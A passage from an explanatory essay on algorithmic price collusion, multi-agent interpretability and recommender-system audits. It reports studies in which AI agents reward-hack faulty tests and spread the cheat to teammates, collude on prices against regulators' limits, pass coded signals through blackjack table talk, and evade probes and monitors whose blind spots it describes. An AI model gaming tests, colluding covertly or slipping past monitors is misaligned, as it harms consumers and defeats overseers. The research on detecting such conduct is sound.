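| First charges 6.50, second charges 8 | 4,050 | 2,700 |

When both firms charge 6, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so 6 is the competitive price. A single company that owned both would charge 8, the monopoly price.

Both firms would rather be at 8 than at 6, but each is tempted to undercut the other. A firm that cuts its price from 8 to 6.50 gains 450 in that period. If its rival then charges 6 for two periods, the first firm's best response is to charge 6 as well, and it loses 400 in each of them. The cut therefore costs it 350 overall. Firms that expect this reaction can stay at 8 without discussing it.

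This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it often doesn't apply. Many economists use "collusion" only when a threat of punishment keeps prices high, because prices can also be high by mistake.

### Learning prices by trial and error

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning that stores everything it learns in a table. Each row stands for a situation, such as the prices both firms charged last period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge next. A cell holds the program's estimate of all the profit, now and later, that would follow from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes it picks one at random to see what happens. It then updates the one cell it used:

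new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × highest value in the next row)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the program values later profit.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both firms charged 8 last period. The cell for staying at 8 holds 72,000, which is what 3,600 a period is worth for ever at this δ. The cell for cutting to 6.50 holds 72,450, so the program cuts its price. It earns 4,050, but the highest value in the next row is only 71,200, because a price war has usually followed. The cell becomes

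0.85 × 72,450 + 0.15 × (4,050 + 0.95 × 71,200) = 72,336

If the other values stay the same, six such cuts bring the cell below 72,000, and the program stops undercutting. Its only information about price wars is the slightly lower number in that cell.

### Two programs in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) made pairs of these programs compete. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, and it remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Its table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 rows, one for each pair of remembered prices, and 3,375 cells. The programs started by choosing at random and experimented less and less over time. They couldn't communicate, and their only information about the market was the prices and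 their own profits. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods. In a typical setting, a session lasted about 850,000 periods.

They measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the worked example, if both firms charged 7, the gain would be (3,500 − 3,200) / (3,600 − 3,200) = 0.75. Calvano and colleagues found average gains between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. In the setting they studied most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

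They also checked whether prices stayed high when the threat of retaliation couldn't work. Programs that gave future profits much less weight, with a δ of 0.35, had a gain of only 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list. Programs with no memory of past prices, which couldn't respond to a price cut, also gained little.

In the most direct test, the researchers waited until the programs had settled on their prices, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then left both to follow their tables. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the firm that made the cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average. If both had been charging 1.78,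 the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut. After a small cut, both programs went below the price that the researchers had imposed, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting back to their old prices.

### What the tables reveal

These programs are unusually easy to interpret. Every number in them has a known meaning, so researchers don't need probes or sparse autoencoders, and they knew what each program would do in all 225 situations. The tables contain only estimates of profit, and no entry represents an intention to overcharge. Researchers can still find the punishment by reading the trained tables, though they couldn't find it by reading the learning formula alone.

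Even so, Calvano and colleagues found the strategies hard to describe. Each session settled on its own prices and its own reactions, and averaging across sessions produced no recognisable pattern. Combining the two tables from one session into a map helped. The map had an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow. In 92% of sessions, the arrows led back to the usual high prices from every starting point. In the session they drew in full, the arrows led first through low prices and then up again.

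One program's table wouldn't have been enough to draw this map. Suppose a row shows that the program charges 1.54 after its rival undercuts it. That price could be a punishment, but ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does. To tell the difference, an inspector has to know how far an ordinary competitor would have cut its price, and whether the reaction makes undercutting unprofitable for this particular rival.

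The researchers also paired trained programs with new partners they had not trained with. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, although the swap itself did not change any program's table. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

This result supports a moderate version of the structural view. One table isn't enough to predict the price, but both together predict it exactly. The price war can therefore be explained entirely by its parts, unlike the grading rule in Mary's class.

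### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on whether real sellers behave like this comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public register. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

Stations don't announce that they use pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a short article by two members of the team, explains the method. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four habits changed within four weeks: how often it changed prices each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. About a fifth of stations met this test. A well-run station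 might both adopt software and earn more, so the team based its estimates on how many of a brand's stations had adopted, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Adopting the pricing software raised stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

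An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), contains two more clues. Margins began to rise only about a year after every station in an area had adopted pricing programs, as might happen if the programs needed time to learn. In areas with two stations, when both had adopted the programs, each also became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but not its price increases.

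The evidence is still indirect. The draft used three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average rise in margins at 9%, so the estimate depends on how researchers identify adopters. The researchers also couldn't see which software a station used. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software, since the remedy depends on whether two stations' programs learned separately to avoid price cuts or both stations get their prices from one supplier.

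### Collusion or incomplete learning?

A program can also charge high prices because it hasn't finished learning. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output, which raised prices. The effect was stronger when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory, so they can't have been punishing each other.

Q-learning is prone to such mistakes because it updates its estimate only for the price it just charged. A low price that did badly a few times early on may look worse than it is, and as the program experiments less, it may never try that price again. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated financial market, where traders can profit by jointly holding back their orders. The Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competitive trading and a cartel's.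 But when the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order, the other didn't react, and the larger order made more money. The programs had stopped placing larger orders because random noise in the market had made them look unprofitable. The problem disappeared when the programs also updated their values for orders they hadn't placed. In the same kind of test in Calvano's pricing market, however, the rival did punish the forced price cut, lowering its own price by 1.3 times as much.

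Economists including John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes trace high prices to how algorithms learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two groups studied programs that explore differently. On their account, programs that try prices at random learn real collusion, while the programs Asker's group analysed explored mechanically. Both groups can be right about the programs they studied, so nobody can tell which explanation applies to a real market without knowing something about the software in use.

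It is also unclear whether firms would choose such programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let simulated firms choose among trained programs and ways of adapting them, then compete for a limited number of rounds. When the firms had equal costs, high prices could result from each firm choosing what was best for itself. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion. Calvano and colleagues had found a gain of 0.71 even when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, but their firms could not choose their programs. Tacit collusion between algorithms therefore looks possible, but less robust than the first simulations suggested.

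### High prices without threats

Prices can also rise when every program works properly and none punishes anyone. In the hand-worked market, suppose the first firm sets its price once a week, and the second uses software that resets its price every minute to whatever earns the most at that moment. The software always charges 4.5 plus a quarter of the first firm's price. The first firm can predict this, so it charges about 6.29, and the second then charges 6.07. They earn 3,214 and 3,315, more than the 3,200 each would earn at the competitive price.

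An inspector who searched the second firm's software for a punishment scheme would find only a rule that earns as much as possible right now. The increase in this example is small, but Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown more generally that prices can rise without collusion when firms compete by choosing algorithms instead of prices. Luo and colleagues cite other work in which one firm commits to its algorithm first and collusive prices are stable without explicit threats. Between their own trained programs, they also found no credible threats, meaning punishments that would increase a program's own profit if carried out.

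A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would therefore miss some of the harm. The weekly price-setter's advantage comes from when each firm can change its price, which is a feature of the market and need not be written into either program.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which makes it impractical for many sellers, but language models can start at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. In each period, the agent received up to 100 periods of market history and the plans it had written in the previous period, then wrote new plans and set a price.

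The researchers tried two sets of instructions. In one, they repeated that profit was the priority. In the other, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without expecting it to matter. When asked, GPT-4 said it would not help sellers collude, so asking the model wouldn't help much.

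The written plans gave some insight into why prices stayed high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and they fell by about as much when the sentence was about undercutting instead. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

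Showing that the agents punished each other is harder. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to care only about the current period, so it had no reason to punish. For a better test, they copied a market in the middle of a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the rival's behavior in the copy and the original.

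Of nine pricing agents given only instructions, GPT-5.2 alone punished a rival's price cut. It matched the cut in full, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But its prices reached a cartel's level in only two of eight sessions. The other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model in two ways. One version practised against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced one model in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the first pair, the rival didn't react, so the cut was profitable. In the second, the rival matched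 the cut, which made it lose money. An auditor who saw only the original prices and profits would have found no difference between the pair that enforced high prices and the one that didn't. But the enforcement was fragile and appeared in only four of nine training runs.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for this test. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the factors that nine models said drove their prices with the factors that best predicted those prices. The most collusive model described its cooperative aims accurately but was wrong about what its prices depended on. GPT-5, whose reasoning matched its behaviour best when three firms competed, also charged more than the competitive price. Accurate reasoning can help an auditor understand a strategy, including one that keeps prices above the competitive level.

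Supervision of the agents has uneven effects too. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of supervision on three models: recording the agent's decisions, asking it once to revise its price, and vetoing the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and requests to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three kinds.

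The models' private notes help explain the differences. DeepSeek's notes described the regulator's limit as a target to exceed, while GPT-5.4 mini's described it as a maximum to stay just below. Claude's notes presented the lower price as something it had discovered about the market. A regulator that tested its rules on one model therefore couldn't assume they would work on another. Anto and Vazquez also collected each agent's public justifications and its answers on a disclosure form. The form was the most informative of the three sources, but none was reliable alone.

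### What regulators could inspect

Legal cases against people who collude rely on evidence that they communicated, because their pricing rule is in their heads. A program's rule is in its code, so the economist Joseph Harrington has suggested that authorities could identify and prohibit rules that promote collusion. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which Harrington co-wrote, warns that programs may learn such rules without any human knowing.

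It is hard to decide what counts as a pricing program's code. The learning formula in a Q-learning program is the same whether the program learns to compete or collude, so inspectors need the trained table. A language model has no such table, and its pricing rule depends on its weights, instructions and the market history it receives. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities and courts could subpoena pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. They would need a working copy of each program, but not an explanation of how it works internally.

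Data audits need even less access. Jason Hartline and colleagues propose checking sellers' regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the hand-worked market, two firms that both charge 8 each have a regret of 450 per period, because either could have earned 4,050 instead of 3,600. If both charge 6, their regret is zero. An auditor needs good estimates of costs and demand to calculate regret, and can't tell from high regret alone whether a seller feared punishment or made a mistake. Low regret doesn't prove that customers paid the competitive price either. With the weekly and minute-by-minute prices, the first firm's regret is only about 14 and the second's is zero.

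A different approach is to restrict what competitors share. By 2023, Clark and Ershov report, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents to landlords, claiming that it helped landlords coordinate on higher rents. The company's later settlement with the Justice Department restricts its use of landlords' recent private data. In 2025, New York passed a law against landlords setting rents with software that combines data from several of them, and California passed one against agreements to use a shared pricing algorithm. To enforce rules like these, investigators mostly need contracts, customer lists and records of who supplied which data. But the rules wouldn't cover two separate programs that learned to punish each other's price cuts.

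| What regulators examine | Access they need | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and learned rules | The program in its trained state | Rules that punish price cuts | High prices without threats, and rules they can't read |
| Reactions to forced price cuts | Working copies and a realistic simulated market | Whether undercutting pays | Reactions to cuts they didn't try |
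| Pricing data | Prices, with estimates of costs and demand | Sellers who keep passing up profit | The reason, and harm that leaves little regret |
| Shared software and data | Contracts, customer lists and data records | Coordination through a common supplier | Separate programs that learn on their own |

Only the first of these requires access to internals. For a small Q-learning program, even that access is convenient rather than necessary, because testers with a copy could run the program in all 225 situations and record each price.

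They can't do this with a language model. If an agent's decision depends on 100 periods of history, even 15 possible prices produce 225¹⁰⁰ histories, a number with more than 230 digits. A model might compete normally in every history that testers try and punish a rival in one they don't. Its activations might show which histories are worth testing. Fish and colleagues, Tran and Yu, and Lee and Park all worked from prices and text, so their results don't show whether activations would help.

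An experiment could test whether access to copies of pricing agents, or to their activations, helps people predict how the agents respond to price cuts. Researchers would prepare 200 pairs of language-model agents that charge similar high prices. A price cut would lead to punishment in only half of the pairs. Three teams would then predict how each pair responds to price cuts that no team has tried, including some after long and unusual histories. The first team would get the prices and written plans, the second would also get copies of the agents to test, and the third would get the copies and the activations.

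Suppose the first team is right about 60% of the pairs and the second about 80%. If the third team also scores about 80%, regulators should demand working copies but not activations. If it scores 95%, activations are clearly worth having. A fourth team could have copies of both agents but the activations of only one agent in each pair, to test how much the score depends on seeing inside both.

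## What reading a group of interacting agents adds

An auditor who can see inside only one of two pricing agents may not be able to tell what the pair will do. Some researchers therefore propose recording the activations of every agent in a group and looking for patterns across them. They agree with interpretability researchers that activations contain useful evidence, and with the structural view that examining one model is not enough.

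*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why the group might matter. In its experiment, groups of nine agents sent requests to two resources, A and B. A group completed all its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. Each prompt contained one of 24 random numbers. The researchers distributed the same 216 prompts in two ways, so that the nine agents in a group had either the same number or nine different ones. Agents chose A 160 times when their group shared a number and 158 times when it didn't, so anyone who studied them one at a time would have found almost no change. But different numbers produced a better mixture of choices within groups, which let nine of the 24 groups complete every job.

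### The same model, alone and in a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

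When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Only the text given to the agents changed, not the model's weights or the rule against cheating.

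Some agents cheated before there was any cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated on their own, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against their spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then found them in the file cheated too, perhaps because even a rejected cheat shows a method that works. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted than after. In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84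 cases where its file contained an accepted cheat.

These results weaken the case for single-model research less than they seem to. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so researchers could learn how the model reacts by giving a single copy a file that contains the cheat. They could also study the model's internals. Vaid trained a probe on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission to cheat), agents averaged 0.49 when the file contained a cheat marked as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label, although the margins of error overlap.

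We can't tell from one copy how often such a file will arise, because that depends on the rest of the team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 69% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁶) that at least one does, and all the others can then read its code.

Teams can also do harm without cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases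 caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, but with Sonnet 4.6 it was only about one point lower.

The model and the goals stayed the same, but each coder was responsible for only one part of the program. Teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In their statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles. The AI model that labelled these behaviours was also given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

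Interventions provide better evidence. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often closed much of the gap, and adding a written safety specification to this was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Activations might have revealed a coder that detected the missed patients and did nothing. But if no coder ever ran the finished program, the agents' activations may have contained no information about those patients for a probe to find.

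All the agents in these two studies had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent, keeping the models, requests and shared resource the same. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also did worse than single agents on tasks involving a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders and bookings.

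Part of the difference is that the single agent had everybody's requests in one place. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was sent this request in at least 94% of team runs, but had it in context in time in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. They found and fixed this problem using logs, without looking inside any model.

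### Combining readings from several agents

Logs are less helpful when agents hide what they are doing. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect collusion from activations. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses a choice and votes, for example on which of two patients should get a liver. In the colluding version, two agents had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push for the worse option. The researchers trained a probe to score each agent and separate colluders from honest agents, then tried five ways of combining the four agents' readings into one number for the group.

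Suppose one committee's scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, and another's are 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8. Both have the same highest score, but the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two is 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0 for the first committee and 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 for the second, where everyone scores high. A large gap suggests that two agents are doing something the others aren't.

Rose and colleagues trained on the committees and tested on other kinds of group. The six new kinds of task included a code review in which one agent submits a security flaw and its partner ignores it. Another was a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to its partner through casual table talk, using a code the pair invented for that game. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a colluding group above an honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover four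 open models.

| Method | What it uses | Six new tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | The highest score | 0.56–0.90 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Deception split | The gap between the top two scores and the bottom two | 0.65–0.92 | 0.40–0.99 |
| Asymmetry probe | The spread, gap and average of the scores | 0.64–0.93 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Activation alignment | How similar the agents' activations are | 0.48–0.73 | 0.76–1.00 |
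| Sorted concatenation | All the agents' activations, joined in order of score | 0.62–0.89 | 0.77–1.00 |

For every model, at least one method scored 0.99 or better on blackjack, where the text contained few obvious signs of collusion. When Claude Sonnet 5 read the table talk after studying examples from the committees, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games with no false alarms. With examples of card counting, it caught all 20, so monitoring the text can work if people know what to look for.

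The evidence for treating the group as a unit is weaker than it appears from these scores. Peak suspicion picks out the most suspicious agent and ignores the relations between agents, yet on the six new tasks it came within 0.04 of the best method for three of the four models. Combining readings helped more in groups of eight, where peak suspicion scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the new tasks and sorted concatenation scored between 0.64 and 0.74. But detection was harder overall in these larger groups, and even the methods that combine readings did not work very well.

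False alarms would also be a problem. When the researchers allowed false alarms for 1% of honest groups, the best method on their most capable model caught 38% of the colluding groups in the new tasks. If one group in a thousand colludes, checking 100,000 groups this way would catch 38 of the 100 colluding groups and wrongly flag 999 honest ones. Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over repeated interactions and work out the statistics for doing so, but leave large-scale tests for later.

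### Finding coalitions without examples

A probe for collusion needs labelled examples of collusion. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, describe a method that needs none. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's activations reduces uncertainty about another's. The researchers record all the agents many times, estimate the mutual information for each pair, and treat the results as the strengths of links in a network. They then look for the split that makes this quantity smallest:

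links cut / total links of one side + links cut / total links of the other side

A side's total is the sum of all the links of each of its members. Suppose agents A and B share 0.8 units of information, C and D share 0.8, and every other pair shares 0.1. Each agent's links then add up to 1. Separating A and B from C and D cuts four weak links, which gives 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Separating A and C from B and D gives 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8, and cutting off A alone gives 1/1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33. The first split has the lowest score, so the likely coalitions are A with B and C with D. There are 2,047 ways to split twelve agents into two sides, so for larger groups the researchers use an approximation. They compute an eigenvector of a matrix built from the links, which gives each agent a number, and separate the agents with negative numbers from the rest.

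The method recovered groups that Berg and colleagues had built into a game for 12 small neural networks. They also tried it on a language model, but they treated the positions of words in a text as agents, so the method remains untested on language models that interact with each other.

Agents can also share information just because they receive the same input. Rival firms that use the same model and the same market data might look like a coalition even if their agents never react to each other. The method also compares only pairs of agents, so it can miss a pattern that involves three. For example, it would miss the pattern if a third agent recorded only whether the two coin tosses in the earlier example differed.

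### From instructed colluders to rival firms

In Rose's committees, the colluders' secret instructions were still in the text the model was processing when the researchers recorded its activations. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise agents with a secret assignment, much as the reward-hacking monitor discussed earlier may have recognised an adapter. Rose and colleagues checked that a probe couldn't separate one random half of the honest agents from the other, but none of those agents had a secret assignment. A better check would be to give two agents a harmless secret assignment, such as planning a colleague's surprise party.

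The results for uninstructed agents add to this doubt. In one test, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a fault kept their messages too short for a proper check. Rose and colleagues counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, though they acknowledge that some of these may have involved poor judgement instead. The agents' text revealed collusion in only two. Sorted concatenation scored 0.73 and activation alignment 0.64, while the three methods that use only the probe's scores did no better than guessing. Another test imitated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents shared information on a message board and broke into the company Hugging Face. Only four agents shared a solution, too few to show whether the probes worked. Nobody has yet tried these methods on pricing agents that learned to keep prices high without instructions.

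All these methods also need readings from every agent. A company that runs its own agents on open models can get them, and so can a provider that monitors its own models. But two rival banks may rent models from different providers that won't show each other their activations. A regulator could ask each provider for a single score per agent. That would be enough for peak suspicion, deception split and the asymmetry probe, but those three methods failed when the two agents approved each other's work. The two methods that found something need full activations, and they can't directly compare agents running on different models.

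Outside the laboratory, the value of group readings would be easiest to test at a single company with its own agent teams. Auditors would check the results of 2,000 ordinary jobs, without looking at activations, to find the ones that did harm nobody asked for. Researchers would then compare three monitors, each adjusted to flag 1% of the harmless jobs. The first would use only the transcripts, the second would use the highest activation-based score from any single agent, and the third would combine all the agents' activations. If they caught 30%, 35% and 60% of the harmful jobs respectively, combining activations would clearly be worthwhile. If the second and third caught equally many, the company could read its agents one at a time. Half the teams should have a safety lead, because a lead that prevented most of the harm might be a better investment than any monitor.

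A regulator could then repeat the comparison in a simulated market, with agents from competing firms and models from several providers. It would measure how much harm it could detect from one score per agent, and how much more it could detect from full activations that the providers made available under supervision. If only the full activations worked, using the method on real markets would probably require a law compelling rival providers to give a regulator simultaneous access to their models.

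## What audits of recommender systems can and cannot explain

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. Social media companies have used machine learning to raise clicks, replies and viewing time for well over a decade, so these systems are probably the longest-running case of people using AI to pursue a proxy on a large scale. Outsiders have examined them by methods ranging from reading the code to changing what thousands of people see, and the results show how much each method can explain.

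### How X ranks a feed

In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its default feed, including the numbers that decide how much each kind of reaction counts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about that code, describes roughly these steps:

1. The system collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.
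3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals. For example, it multiplies a stranger's score by 0.75, and an author's second post by 0.625 so that one person doesn't fill the feed.
5. It selects 50 posts, removes any that break its visibility rules, and shows 35.

Suppose a user could see either a stranger's post insulting the party she votes for or a friend's post about a new garden. If asked, she would say she wanted more posts like the friend's and fewer like the stranger's. The weights below are X's, but the predicted values are invented, and the other predictions are left out.

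| Prediction | Weight | Insulting post | Adds | Garden post | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 12% | 0.060 |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 0.150 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.001% | −0.002 |
| Seconds spent looking | 0.004 | 20 | 0.080 | 15 | 0.060 |
| Total | | | 0.227 | | 0.143 |

The discount for strangers lowers the insulting post's score to 0.170, but it still ranks above the garden post, even though she is three times as likely to like the garden post. The insulting post ranks higher because she might argue with it, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. If the weight for replies were 3.4 instead of 5, the garden post would come first.

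The weights apply to predictions about what this user will do, not to the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. Some people misread the weight for reports as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5 = 468). Reports are also so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect.

X had noticed the problem with replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X therefore increased the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier called this a 15x boost and said it reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code JOPR examined, the boost adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, so the weight becomes 20, which is four times as large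 rather than fifteen. That would still be enough in the example, where it raises the garden post's score to 0.218.

### What the code leaves out

Published code is good evidence about what a company is optimising. When Twitter first released part of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted reply carried the same weight as 27 reposts or 54 likes, according to figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026, a predicted reply carried the same weight as ten likes. Learning this did not require interpreting a neural network, because people chose the weights and wrote them down outside the model.

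But the 2023 release lacked the model's weights, several key parameters and the data. When X published new code in January 2026, researchers again complained that it didn't provide the transparency they needed, Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release was much better. It made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and lets outsiders run some of the systems, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

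Even good releases go out of date quickly. In October Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two more changes to the ranking, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Instagram's feed relies on several models that change often, as Meta explains in *Instagram Feed AI system* (2026). Readers of the published code also can't confirm that the live site uses the same code and settings.

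A feed can also favour one political side without any code written to make it do so. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk wouldn't need to tell his programmers to give X a right-wing slant. If populist posts provoke more reactions, a model trained on reactions will learn to promote them.

Researchers can measure such a slant by comparing feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in 2023 with the algorithm and without it. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts, to 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%, and posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The comparison shows what the algorithm promoted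 but not why, which the code could help explain. If an up-to-date copy of the code contained no political settings and produced the same slant, the model probably learned the slant from users.

Researchers could look in Phoenix's activations for a difference between predictions of angry and friendly replies. If they found one, X could weight the two kinds of reply differently. But X also has the text of millions of past replies, and it would probably be easier to have a language model sort those by tone.

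### Five kinds of audit

Reading the code is only one way to study a recommender system, and each of the others answers a different question.

| Audit | What auditors do | What they can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Read or run what the company publishes | Which reactions the ranking rewards | What the live system does, if it differs |
| Automated test accounts | Create accounts that follow a script, and record the recommendations | How one kind of behaviour changes what the system recommends | Whether real people behave that way |
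| Donated data | Ask volunteers to share their feeds, often with a browser extension | What real people see, and whether they want it | What the feed does to them |
| Experiments with the platform | Have the company change some users' feeds at random | Effects on large numbers of users | Effects on users who didn't take part |
| Independent experiments | Pay people to change their settings, or re-rank their feeds in the browser | The same effects, without needing the company's permission | Small effects, since samples are smaller |

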